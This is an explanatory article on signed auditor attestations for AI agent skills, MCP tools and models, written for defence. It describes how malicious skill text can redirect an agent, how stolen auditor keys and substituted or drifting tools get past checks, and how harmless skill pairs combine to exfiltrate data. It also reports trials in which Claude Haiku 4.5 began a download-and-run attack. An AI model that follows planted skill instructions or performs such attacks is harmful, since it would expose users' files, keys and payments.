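# Auditor attestations for approving AI content as safe, and the risk of a compromised auditor key

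## What is an auditor attestation, and why does it become a trust anchor?

An auditor attestation is a signed statement in which someone other than the publisher judges whether a piece of content is safe. In AI the content is often a skill, a folder of written instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task. It can also be a tool description, a dataset, a model file, or a developer's safety report. A company that trusts the auditor can then accept the content without examining it.

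Suppose a wholesaler runs an AI agent that handles supplier invoices. To read invoices in awkward formats, the agent tries to load a skill it found in a public registry. Nobody at the wholesaler has read the skill, but a security firm has read it and signed a statement that it is safe.

That statement matters because both the text and the scripts in a skill can do harm. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model cannot reliably separate a skill's text from the instructions it is supposed to obey, so a malicious description can redirect an agent before any script runs. Snyk, a security company, describes installing a skill as giving an agent the ability to execute logic on the user's behalf, potentially with access to files, API keys and production systems.

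The invoice skill is the *artefact*, the exact content being approved. It includes the whole folder, since changing a helper script can do as much harm as changing the instructions. The security firm is the *auditor*, and the wholesaler is the *relying party*, which will use the artefact because of what the auditor signed.

The auditor identifies the exact folder it examined by running the folder's bytes through a hash function such as SHA-256, which returns a 256-bit fingerprint called a *digest*. Changing one comma in the instructions changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second folder with the same digest. The auditor then writes a short statement, in effect "the folder with this digest is safe", and signs it with a *signing key*, a secret number that only the auditor should hold. Anyone can have the matching public key and use it to check that the statement was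 signed with that secret key and has not changed since. The statement and its signature together are the *attestation*.

The wholesaler's program for loading skills keeps a *trust list* of the auditors and public keys whose attestations it accepts. It computes the digest of the downloaded folder, compares it with the digest in the statement, and checks the signature against a key on the list. If both checks pass, the skill loads. The program doesn't verify the listed key in a similar way. It accepts the key because somebody at the wholesaler put it on the list. A key or authority that a verifier accepts without further proof, and uses as the basis for its other trust, is a *trust anchor*.

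### Publisher, build and verdict

A signature on the invoice skill could mean several things, and people often read more into it than the signer meant. According to *Software attestations* in SLSA, a set of guidelines for securing the software supply chain, a bare signature over a file conveys a single bit of information. The signer and verifier have to agree beforehand what that bit means, such as "we made this" or "this is fit for use". An attestation in SLSA's sense states the claim explicitly. Its subject identifies the artefacts, usually by digest, and its predicate holds the claim about them. The signature then shows only who made the statement.

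One possible claim is about who published the skill. *Domain-Verified Skills (DVS) Protocol* (Zhou, 2026) proposes relying on this claim alone, so that an agent trusts a skill because of the web address that serves it, without third-party certification. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, recommends in *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise* that publishers sign a digest covering the instructions and every resource file. That would let the wholesaler detect tampering after publication, but it would not help if the publisher were the attacker.

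A different claim describes how the artefact was built. SLSA's provenance format can record the build command and all the dependencies used. For the invoice skill, such a record might show which public repository the folder came from and which automated process produced it, but the record can be accurate even if the skill is malicious.

The remaining claim is that somebody examined the skill and judged it safe. Only this claim is an auditor attestation, and only if it comes from a party other than the publisher.

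The three are easy to confuse because one organisation may make all of them in a single release. NVIDIA, the chip maker, scans the skills it publishes, has them reviewed and then signs the folder. Its *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* distinguishes scanning, which checks whether the content appears safe to ship, from signing, which lets users check whether what shipped is what the reviewers saw. *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, also from NVIDIA, states that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." NVIDIA is both publisher and reviewer here, so even its scan report is a publisher's account of its own work.

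SLSA defines a "verification summary", in which a verifier, who may well be a third party, signs a judgement that an artefact has met a given SLSA level. But that judgement is about how the artefact was built. An auditor who wants to sign a safety verdict can use other formats. Xygeni, a vendor of supply-chain tools, lists predicates for vulnerability scans and test results among the standard formats of in-toto, the framework that SLSA's attestations draw on.

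*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) builds the distinction into the skill's manifest, the file that declares what the skill may do. According to the paper, a signed manifest ties the skill to the signer's name but doesn't prove how the skill behaves, so the manifest must also state one of four verification levels, from "unverified" to "formal". The agent's software rejects a manifest that claims a higher level than its signer has authority to attest. A signer whose identity is trusted may therefore still lack the authority to declare the skill tested.

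### Two other meanings of "attestation"

Accountants first used the word "attestation" for a formal engagement in which an independent practitioner examines something another party is responsible for, such as a company's security controls over the past year, and reports an opinion on it. The auditor of the invoice skill also gives an outside judgement that others rely on. But accountants write for human readers, usually about an organisation or a period, while this auditor gives a verdict on one set of bytes, in a form that a program can check.

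The other meaning, from hardware, causes more trouble because it turns up in the same AI systems. In remote attestation, a chip measures the software loaded on a machine and signs a report of the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes one such scheme, in which hardware-backed records link an agent's runtime environment to the software, policies and tools it used. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), an agent presents such a report to a user in a chat, and the user can verify it against Amazon's signature.

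A chip's report could confirm that the wholesaler's agent loaded the exact invoice skill the auditor examined, but not that the skill is harmless. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) considers having the hardware report cover the set of signed skills available in a session. This would provide strong evidence that nobody had altered those skills since signing, but confidence in their safety would still depend on how rigorously the signing authority had evaluated them.

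### Who gives verdicts, and in what form

Scanners attached to registries supply many of the verdicts on skills today. Vercel runs skills.sh, an open directory of skills, and its *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* reports audits of more than 60,000 skills with the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. The skills.sh installer shows the results before it installs a skill. Gen (2026) calls its part "independent safety verification" and publishes the results as web pages. For example, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *agent-platform-skill-registry* (2026) gives a skill for managing Google Cloud's skill registry the word "Pass", a date, a risk level of "safe" and three short paragraphs of analysis.

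ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, relies on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. As OpenClaw explains the procedure, ClawHub packs each new skill into a ZIP file, computes its SHA-256 digest and looks the digest up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no AI analysis of that bundle, ClawHub uploads it and a language model examines the whole package. A "benign" verdict brings automatic approval, a "suspicious" one a warning, and a "malicious" one a block on downloads. ClawHub repeats the scan every day. (How often such scanners are right is a separate matter, for a later section.)

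Security firms also sell the service directly. CertiK (2026), known for auditing blockchain code, offers a scanner that returns a score from 0 to 100 and a pass, warn or fail verdict, which marketplaces can display as a trust signal. Chainguard (2026) rewrites other people's skills to meet its rules, then republishes them with an audit trail. It is therefore vouching for versions it changed itself, which somewhat blurs the roles of author and auditor.

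These verdicts reach the relying party in very different forms. The comparison below includes a small scanning service, described in SkillAudit's *API Docs*, and SIGIL, a research design by Shen and colleagues.

| Where the verdict comes from | What the relying party gets | Auditor's signature | Link to the exact content |
|---|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | Web page, or a machine-readable record with pass, warn or fail | No field for one in the documented record | None in the audit record; a separate record holds the skill's hash |
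| ClawHub, according to OpenClaw | Web page with a link to VirusTotal's report | None described | ClawHub submits the skill by digest |
| SkillAudit | Certificate | A code made with a shared secret | Content hash in the certificate |
| NVIDIA, for its own skills | Scan report, descriptive "skill card" and signature file | The publisher signs | Signature covers the folder |
| SIGIL, designed by Shen and colleagues | Verdict of safe, unsafe or abstain, recorded in a registry | Each auditor signs | Identifier computed from the content |

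The gap in the first row would affect the wholesaler if it took its verdict from skills.sh. Its software would receive an auditor's name, the word "pass" and a date. The record has no digest, so the software could not tell whether the publisher had changed the invoice skill after the audit. It also could not check that Gen or Snyk gave the verdict, because no signature from either firm comes with it. The wholesaler would be trusting the registry's website to pass the result on faithfully, so the trust anchor for an unsigned verdict is the platform that displays it.

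SkillAudit's documentation calls its certificate signed, but the signature is an HMAC, a code that the maker and the checker both compute from the same secret. Anyone who can check the code can also forge one, and outsiders cannot use a public key to verify the certificate.

Research designs are the clearest examples of what the wholesaler needs. In SIGIL, at least five auditors claim each submitted skill for review. Each auditor examines it by any method they choose and returns a signed report with a vote, a list of risks found and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) uses a language model as the auditor. The model runs the submitted material, including any model weights, in a sandbox to test whether it can do what its publisher claims, which is a narrower question than whether it is safe. The model then signs a report.

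Evaluators of frontier AI models, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, publish reports for people to read, but it is unclear whether any of them also signs a machine-checkable verdict on a particular model file. Such a verdict would be of limited use to most customers of a closed model, because they reach the model over the internet and cannot compute the digest of a file they don't hold. They would also need something like a chip's report to connect the evaluated model with the one answering them. This problem does not arise for datasets and safety documents, because anyone who holds the file can compute its digest.

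### Why the judgement moves to the auditor, and the trust to its key

The simplest reason to delegate auditing is the number of skills. Shen and colleagues cite a collection of 238,180 distinct skills from three distribution platforms and GitHub. The wholesaler needs only a handful of these, but its agent may choose among them while it works, and each update needs another check. Another reason is that few companies that want their invoices read employ anyone who can spot an instruction crafted to mislead a language model. Vendors offer to relieve companies of this work. NVIDIA presents its skill cards as removing the need for a manual audit at each installation, and VirusTotal (2026) has plugins that show its verdict next to the file an agent is about to use.

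Sometimes the relying party cannot examine the content. SIGIL lets developers sell skills in encrypted form. Auditors can decrypt a skill to review it, but buyers cannot see it until they have paid, so they must decide whether to buy it based on the auditors' verdict.

A company can review content itself. OWASP relays advice from the security firm Trail of Bits to curate an approved internal marketplace and control who may publish to it. This is sensible where there are staff to do it, but the company's agents then rely on an internal reviewer's approval just as they would on an outside auditor's, though on a smaller scale.

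Choosing an auditor is itself a judgement that the relying party cannot avoid. On one ClawHub page, a skill for managing signing keys carries the verdict "suspicious" from VirusTotal and "benign" from OpenClaw's own scanner. A program needs to know in advance whose word counts, and the trust list settles that. Once the list exists, the wholesaler's rule for accepting an artefact *a* comes to this:

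> Accept *a* if there is a signed statement whose subject is the digest of *a*, whose verdict is "safe", and whose signature is valid under a public key on the trust list.

This rule doesn't check what the skill does when it runs. The auditor may have spent a week on the invoice skill, but the wholesaler's software checks only for a digest, a verdict and a valid signature. A thief who copied the signing key that morning could supply all three for a skill that redirects payments. The wholesaler meant to trust the auditing firm's competence and honesty, but its software accepts approvals from anyone who can sign with the firm's key.

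*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined eleven agent frameworks and found that they load a skill's instructions without validating them or attributing them to a source. When a framework does check a skill's origin, it uses the information only to grant permissions, never to refuse them. An attacker therefore loses little by lacking an attestation and may gain extra privileges by forging one.

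Attestations still depend on the signing key, even when the checks around them improve. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) aims to prove mechanically that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. Combined with signing, its methods limit the risk of a maliciously inserted skill to cases where an attacker has compromised the keyholder, a risk the paper describes as common to every system of signed artefacts. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) finds a similar limit for the records that auditors read. Logging, signing, outside witnesses and attestation each remove someone's chance to falsify the record, but none of them protects against compromise of the root on which the attestation rests.

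## How is an approval checked before the content is used?

Software that checked only for a digest, a verdict and a valid signature would load a lot of content that it should refuse. The other conditions it should check are easiest to see by following the invoice skill from the auditor to the agent.

### From the auditor's desk to the agent

The security firm must first identify the exact files it is examining. A label such as "version 1.4 of the invoice skill" is not enough, because the publisher can put the same label on different files next week. NVIDIA's *Supply Chain Verification*, a guide to checking software for AI infrastructure, warns that version tags are mutable and advises readers to resolve a tag to a digest first. The firm and the wholesaler must also convert the folder to bytes in the same way. If one tool includes the files' dates and the other omits them, an unchanged folder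 produces two different digests and the wholesaler rejects a legitimate skill.

The firm examines the frozen copy and records the result. A common format for this record is the in-toto *statement*. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines fields for the subject, the predicate, the format version and the type of claim. The subject may list several artefacts and name each one, but software matches them only by digest, so renaming a file doesn't affect the match.

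A statement may give several digests of the same artefact, computed with different hash functions, and a match on any one of them is enough. If the wholesaler's software still accepted MD5, an old and weak hash function, a dishonest publisher could build a harmless skill and a harmful one with the same MD5 digest, then submit the harmless one for audit. Its approval would also match the harmful one. In-toto therefore requires both sides to agree on acceptable hash functions, and the match fails if they have none in common.

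In-toto leaves the content of the predicate open. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines the closest ready-made predicate for a verdict, with fields for the verifier, the time of verification, the address where the artefact belongs, the policy the verifier applied, and a result of PASSED or FAILED. The policy entry should include a digest of the policy's text, so that any later change to the text can be detected. An auditor of skills could use the policy field to record the scope of its work, for example that it read the instructions and scripts for hidden commands but did not test the skill on real invoices.

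The firm signs the statement and publishes it, for example beside the skill or in a *transparency log*, a public append-only record in which anyone can detect altered or deleted entries. Any change to the statement invalidates the signature, so readers don't have to trust the host to leave it unaltered. But a dishonest host can still withhold a statement, and has a motive to do so when the verdict is bad.

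When the agent needs the skill, the wholesaler's software fetches the folder and the statement, runs its checks, and loads the skill or refuses it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* sets out the steps in order. The software parses the manifest and rejects unknown fields, looks up the signer in its list, and verifies the signature over the manifest and content together. Next it checks that the signer may vouch for material of this sensitivity, that the user may load it, and that the claimed verification level is within the signer's authority. It registers the skill's declared capabilities only after all these checks pass. If any step fails, the software stops the load and records the failure. The software also rejects an old signed manifest once it has seen a newer one for the same skill. Otherwise an attacker could serve an old version with a known vulnerability, and its signature would still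 be valid.

### The acceptance rule

Written out in full, the wholesaler's rule for an artefact *a* at time *t* is:

> Accept *a* if there is a statement *s*, with signature σ and public key *k*, such that
>
> H(*a*) ∈ subject(*s*) **and** Verify(*k*, *s*, σ) = true **and** (*k*, auditor(*s*)) ∈ *L* **and** verdict(*s*) satisfies *P* **and** *t* ≤ expiry(*s*) **and** none of *s*, *k* and auditor(*s*) is in *R*(*t*).

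H is the hash function, *L* the trust list and *P* the wholesaler's policy. *R*(*t*) is the set of statements, keys and auditors that an authorized party has revoked by time *t*. Each condition rules out cases that the others allow.

| If the software skips this check | It will load |
|---|---|
| The digest matches | A folder that someone changed after the audit |
| The signature verifies | A folder with a verdict that anyone could have typed |
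| The key is on the trust list | A folder whose attacker made a new key and signed his own verdict |
| The verdict meets the policy | A folder with a signed "unsafe", or with a "safe" that covers only a virus scan |
| The statement has not expired | A folder whose auditor worked before a later kind of attack was known |
| Nothing is in the revoked set | A folder whose auditor has withdrawn the verdict, or whose approval came from a key reported stolen |

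People can easily forget to check the trust list, because a tool that prints "signature valid" seems to have completed the check. *Verified Builds*, a practitioner's guide to software signing, notes that a policy that checks only validity accepts anything signed by anyone.

The rule pairs each key with an auditor because an auditor's key should count only for that auditor's verdicts. SLSA requires this, and in its example GitHub can sign for GitHub's build service but not for Google's deployment service. If the wholesaler lists one firm to scan for viruses and another to read instructions, someone who stole the scanning firm's key should not be able to issue verdicts in the other firm's name.

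The policy has to check what the content is for, as well as whether it was judged "safe". If the auditor has also approved a skill that deletes old files, an attacker who controls the download could send that skill and its genuine attestation in place of the invoice skill. The digest would match, the signature would verify and the verdict would be favourable. SLSA's check that the statement contains the expected address prevents this substitution.

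Expiry and revocation are the weak part of the published formats. Neither SLSA's seven mandatory steps for verifying a summary nor the seven loading steps in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* include a check for either. A relying party can impose its own maximum age if the statement has a date, but SLSA made the date optional in version 1.1. Revocation is harder to add. The software can check a digest or a signature with the files it already has, but to check for revocation it must query an outside source, and it needs a rule for what to do if it gets no response.

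### Claims about models and datasets

Models and datasets raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue that organisations accept weights, adapters and datasets with accompanying claims that aren't bound to the files. They propose a "promotion gate", a checkpoint that an artefact must pass before anyone trains on it, fine-tunes it or deploys it.

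The gate reads two bundles of claims. Training claims describe how the artefact was made: the datasets and their digests, the training scripts, the software environment, a summary of the settings, the hardware and the run's logs. The producer issues them as in-toto predicates bound to the artefact's digest and signs them through Sigstore, a signing service that uses short-lived certificates. Release claims concern safe use and cover the file format, any embedded code, scan results, a minimal set of security and evaluation checks, and the permissions the artefact will need. They use CycloneDX, a format for bills of materials, and come with the scan reports and signatures as evidence.

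The gate first enforces safe file formats, then verifies any signatures and provenance present, and finally scans packages and embedded code. It can also use signals from a sandbox if the organisation already runs one. It returns "allow", "quarantine" or "block". In the paper's example, a team pulls a model checkpoint from a public hub. The checkpoint has no signing identity and is in a format that can execute code while loading. The gate scans it, quarantines it and records what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If a test load in a sandbox then starts unexpected processes or contacts outside machines, the decision becomes "block".

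Quarantine is a sensible addition to the plain accept-or-refuse rule, because a missing signature today indicates carelessness far more often than an attack. But the proposal is a four-page position paper with an evaluation plan and no measurements. Tan and colleagues concede that static analysis cannot reliably find a subtle backdoor in a model's weights. The scheme also does not stop a producer from signing its own scan results, so a relying party using the gate for auditor attestations would need to decide which claims it accepts only from outsiders.

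### ERC-7512 and the name behind a key

The most explicit format for an outside auditor's approval comes from Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. Projects often pay auditors to review these programs. The Ethereum proposal *Onchain Representation for Audits* (ERC-7512) defines a signed summary of such a review that another program can read.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
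| Auditor: name | The auditor's name, for display |
| Auditor: uri | Where to read more about the auditor |
| Auditor: authors | The people who did the audit and wrote it up |
| issuedAt | When the auditor issued the original audit |
| ercs | Technical standards the contract fully implements; may be empty |
| auditedContract | The blockchain's identifier and the contract's address on it |
| auditHash | Hash of the full audit report |
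| auditUri | Where to retrieve the report |
| signedAt | When the auditor signed the summary |
| auditorSignature | The signature scheme and the signature itself |

The proposal's example is a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The operator lists the keys of the auditors it accepts. Someone who wants to register a token submits a signed summary, and a program checks that the signature matches a listed key and that the token meets the required standard. The proposal still recommends a manual step before the operator activates the token.

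The summary has no field for findings, expiry or revocation. It identifies the contract by address and doesn't include a digest of the code. The owners of some contracts can replace the code without changing the address, and the proposal leaves that problem to auditors and implementers.

Under "How to assign a specific Signing Key to an Auditor?" the proposal suggests that auditors publish their public keys on a website, a professional page or social media. It puts a shared repository of keys out of scope and defers key management to future extensions. The name in the summary is therefore not proof of who signed it, because a forger can write any firm's name there and sign with his own key. Only the bridge operator's list links the name to a key, and the operator copied that key from a web page. Anyone who controlled the page at the time could have supplied a different key.

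In *ERC-7512*, the forum thread about the proposal, several participants suggested remedies: an open registry that matches blockchain addresses to firms, a company's own whitelist of auditors, or a file on the auditor's official domain. Each remedy relies on whoever keeps the list or the domain. A participant from Trustblock, which runs such a registry, said he had not seen many auditors sign their audits or keep track of the addresses they had reviewed.

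The owner of an auditing firm, Callisto, pointed out in the thread that the format allows only favourable reports, which is a problem for the acceptance rule in general. If two auditors find nothing and a third finds a critical flaw, a rule that requires only one good verdict will still accept the skill. The wholesaler could amend its policy to refuse any skill that a listed auditor has signed as unsafe, but this works only if the wholesaler sees every verdict, which a dishonest host can prevent.

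### The gap between audit and use

Suppose all the conditions hold. The content that acts on the wholesaler's invoices may still differ from what the auditor examined.

A digest catches edits made after approval as long as the software computes it from the bytes it is about to load, every time it loads them. If the software checks only at installation, it can miss what Shen and colleagues call local tampering, in which an attacker alters the copy stored on the user's machine. Their SIGIL design blocks this attack with a mandatory loader.

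Tools are harder to check than skills. Agents commonly reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the server behind a tool may run on someone else's computer. The wholesaler then has no program to hash, only the tool's name, description and list of inputs. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently, for example by rewriting a description while every identifier stayed the same. More worryingly, 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved their connection address to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan does not claim that these were attacks, and many were presumably ordinary maintenance. But the registry stores no tool definitions, so approving a registry entry cannot establish what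 the tools will do.

An unchanged version number does not guarantee that a tool still behaves as it did when it was approved. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 MCP servers received the same requests over 77 days. Seven tools drifted in their answers, although every recorded server version stayed the same. In a trial with tools that turned hostile after approval, testing a tool's behaviour just before use cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

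The software on the wholesaler's side may not detect even a visible change. *SchemaCaps* (2026) reports a test in which a file-reading tool lost its restriction to a safe folder mid-session and gained an input for an outside web address, while its name and description stayed the same. One of the standard MCP software development kits sent the widened call without showing any difference. The scanner mcp-scan gave no warning because it hashed only the description.

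Hashing the whole definition would catch the change, but it would have required 2,004 new approvals for the existing tools that *SchemaCaps* examined, 807 of them for changes to a title or description only. Those 807 changes should still require approval when an AI agent uses the tools, since a description alone can carry an attack. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked MCP descriptions for 89 days, recommends binding each review to the exact content and periodically rechecking all entries, because rechecking only those that have changed before misses too many others.

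An artefact can also stay byte-for-byte identical and still fetch new content when it runs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes a server that loads its core code from an outside host, which an attacker breaks into after the approval to replace the code. A skill can create the same risk with one sentence of English, such as "before reading an invoice, fetch the current formatting rules from this address". The digest covers the sentence and the address, but not the rules. An auditor can reject such a skill or require it to include a digest for every file it fetches, and the wholesaler can block the skill's network access. The auditor should at least mention the problem in the verdict. In SLSA's summary, leaving out the count of dependencies means that the verifier makes no claim about them.

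Finally, two skills that are harmless alone can do harm together. The invoice skill reads files but never uses the network, while a currency skill does the reverse. Once the wholesaler installs both, its agent can read a file and send it away. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how common such pairs are. They took 1,520 skills from ClawHub and kept the 651 that matched none of ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, which gave 211,575 pairs. A scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs. However, the scanner flags pairs broadly, and a human reviewer who audited 200 of the flagged pairs confirmed a weighted 18.2% of them. Under a further assumption, about 4% of all pairs, or some 8,600, would be confirmed.

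How often these pairs lead to harm depends on the model that runs them. When directly asked to download and run a file, with a suitable pair installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the attack in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The pair makes the harmful act possible, but the trials do not show that it makes a model more likely to comply, because compliance in a control was highest with no skills installed.

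An auditor cannot remove this danger by examining one skill more closely, because it comes from the combination of installed skills, which only the relying party knows. Nobody can review every combination in advance either. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) points out that in a densely connected collection, the number of possible chains of *k* skills grows roughly as the *k*-th power of the number installed. Wang and colleagues suggest isolating skills from one another and checking the combination at installation, which the wholesaler's own software can do in under a millisecond.

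### Letting the hardware report the audit

The acceptance rule relies on the auditor's account of what happened during the audit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of that account with a report from a chip. The design uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is an isolated part of a computer with hardware-encrypted memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there.

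The enclave starts from a published software image and generates a new key pair. The chip signs a report that contains the public key and measurements of the image. Once the model's provider and the auditor have checked this report, the provider encrypts its model and sends it to the enclave, and the auditor does the same with its test code and data. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the tests, and the chip signs a second report that links the digests of the model, the code and the data to the result. The enclave publishes that report in a transparency log.

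When a customer later sends a prompt, an enclave confirms that the model it has loaded matches the digest in the log. It returns the answer with a report linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. This lets customers of a closed model check that the model that answered them is the one that was audited, which they otherwise couldn't do.

This is strong evidence that a particular test, run on a particular model, gave a particular score, but it doesn't show that the test was any good. If a model is too large for the enclave, an intentional loophole in the design also lets the provider submit a compressed copy, with a report that the copy came from the original. The score then applies only to the copy, and the customer has to assume that the original behaves much the same.

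Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation, and compared the enclave with ordinary machines.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
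| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor (GPU), uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in its measurements that is the ratio for the ordinary four-core processor. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor. Most of the cost therefore comes from running a language model without a GPU rather than from the enclave. According to the paper, enclaves with GPU support should bring the overhead down to perhaps five times. The prototype is fast enough for short hand-made tests but not for long ones.

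*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) extends the idea from fixed benchmarks to an AI auditor. This auditor runs inside the enclave, examines private code or documents, and attaches a hardware report to its answers.

All these reports also depend on a signature the chip makes with the hardware maker's secret key (Amazon's in the prototype). A relying party must put the maker's key on its trust list along with the digest of the approved enclave image. Anyone who could sign with the secret key could forge a report of a benchmark that never ran, for any model and with any score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which report to believe. But the model and the test data would then be in several enclaves, and a breach of any one would leak both.

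## How much does an approval tell us about safety?

A valid signature on the invoice skill's approval shows that someone holding the security firm's key gave the verdict, but not that the verdict is right. If the firm's reviewer overlooks a hidden command and signs "safe" in good faith, every condition of the acceptance rule still holds, and the wholesaler's software loads the skill. The approval's value depends on how often the firm's "safe" verdicts are correct, which the rule does not take into account.

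### Three scanners on one registry

The automated scanners that registries use rarely flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 skills, the latest public versions on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. The team works at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, SkillSpector. VirusTotal combines about seventy antivirus engines and looks mainly for known malware in the bundled files. A static analyser matches patterns in code and text, such as an exposed password. SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to check, among other things, whether a skill takes more power than its stated purpose needs.

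Koc and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if a scanner called it suspicious or malicious. For each pair of scanners, they divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The static analyser and SkillSpector had the highest overlap, at 10.4% (3,511 of 33,779 skills). At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 skills were flagged by all three.

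The overlap between SkillSpector and the static analyser is only 10.4% largely because SkillSpector flagged almost half of the registry, while the static analyser flagged about one skill in fifteen. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyser did, and even if it had flagged all of them, the overlap would have been at most 13.5%. VirusTotal and the static analyser are a fairer comparison because each flagged about 7% of the registry. Of the 9,073 skills flagged by at least one of these two, both flagged 586, or 6.5%, compared with about 340 expected by chance. The paper's measure of agreement, which corrects for chance, is below 0.09 for every pair, where 1 is perfect agreement.

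None of this shows which scanner is right, partly because they look for different things. A script that steals passwords is a different problem from a legitimate skill with excessive permissions, and a tool can be good at finding one but miss the other. ClawHub bases its final verdict on the scanners' results and other information, such as a skill's origin. Of the 206 skills it called malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of the 25,504 it called suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%.

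Two cases from the paper show that being risky, being malicious and being harmful to the user are different things. One skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files through the user's logged-in session. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100 and ClawHub labeled it clean. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, since the score describes a risk that the user knowingly accepts. Another skill openly offers to get a browser past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawHub labeled it malicious, although the person who installs it may not be the victim.

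The other part of the reason is that nobody has established the correct verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the final verdict for 99.6% of the skills, with no published human check. SkillSpector also relies partly on a language model, so where it agrees with the final verdict, the two may just be judging skills in similar ways. Koc and colleagues state that they measured agreement, not correctness. *After the Party* (2026), another study of the registry, notes that they left human adjudication to future work.

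### Error rates on labelled skills

Measuring how often a scanner is wrong requires running it on skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, testing six scanners on 1,477 skills, of which 886 were malicious and 591 harmless. They kept the original labels for skills that researchers had built as test cases, and checked skills from real registries by hand. They could confirm only 95 of the 157 skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious.

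These independent testers got malicious skills past all six scanners. The rates differed enormously, as a selection of the results shows.

| Scanner | Language model behind it | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked | A pass divides the odds of malice by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rule-based scanner | None | 92.6% | 0% | 1.1 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% | 3 |
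| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% | 14 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% | 7 |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% | 17 |
| skill-vetter (community-made) | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 13 |

The last column follows from the two before it. It is the share of harmless skills that pass, divided by the share of malicious skills that pass, and it comes closest to answering the question of what an approval is worth. Suppose that one skill in 100 on some registry is malicious. A pass from skill-vetter would lower the chance for a given skill to about one in 1,300. A pass from ClawHub's rule-based scanner would leave it at about one in 108, so that scanner's approval says almost nothing, even though it never blocked a harmless skill. (ClawHub runs other scanners as well.)

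A block is weaker evidence than a pass in this example. Because harmless skills are much more common, about seven in eight of the skills that skill-vetter blocked would be harmless. Many false alarms in the test came from a scanner flagging ordinary behaviour, such as a phone-call skill sending its access key to the service that had issued it.

These figures hold only for skills like those in the test, and researchers had constructed nearly three quarters of the malicious ones. Scores on skills from real registries tended to be lower and more varied. On one such set, AI-Infra-Guard scored 0.79 when it used the language model Qwen3.6 and 0.16 when it used DeepSeek-V4, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms. That set was unusually hard because all its harmless skills had previously been labelled malicious. Still, changing a scanner's language model in effect makes it a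 different auditor, and the scanner's name alone does not reveal the change.

### Carelessness and malice

Most bad findings seem to reflect poor documentation. *Trust No Skill*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a survey of all 49,943 skills that OpenClaw's registry listed in early 2026. Unit 42 used a fixed list of 29 capabilities to compare what each skill claimed to do with what its code and instructions would do. It found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of the skills.

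Unit 42 then sorted 163,754 mismatches by likely cause, using fixed rules for about two thirds of them and a language model for the rest. It attributed 81.1% to developer oversight, most commonly documentation errors, and 18.9% to hostile intent. These are shares of mismatches, and one skill can have many. Of the skills in the registry, 5.0% contained a multi-step attack pattern, such as reading a secret and then sending it elsewhere, and a further 16.8% contained a single hostile step.

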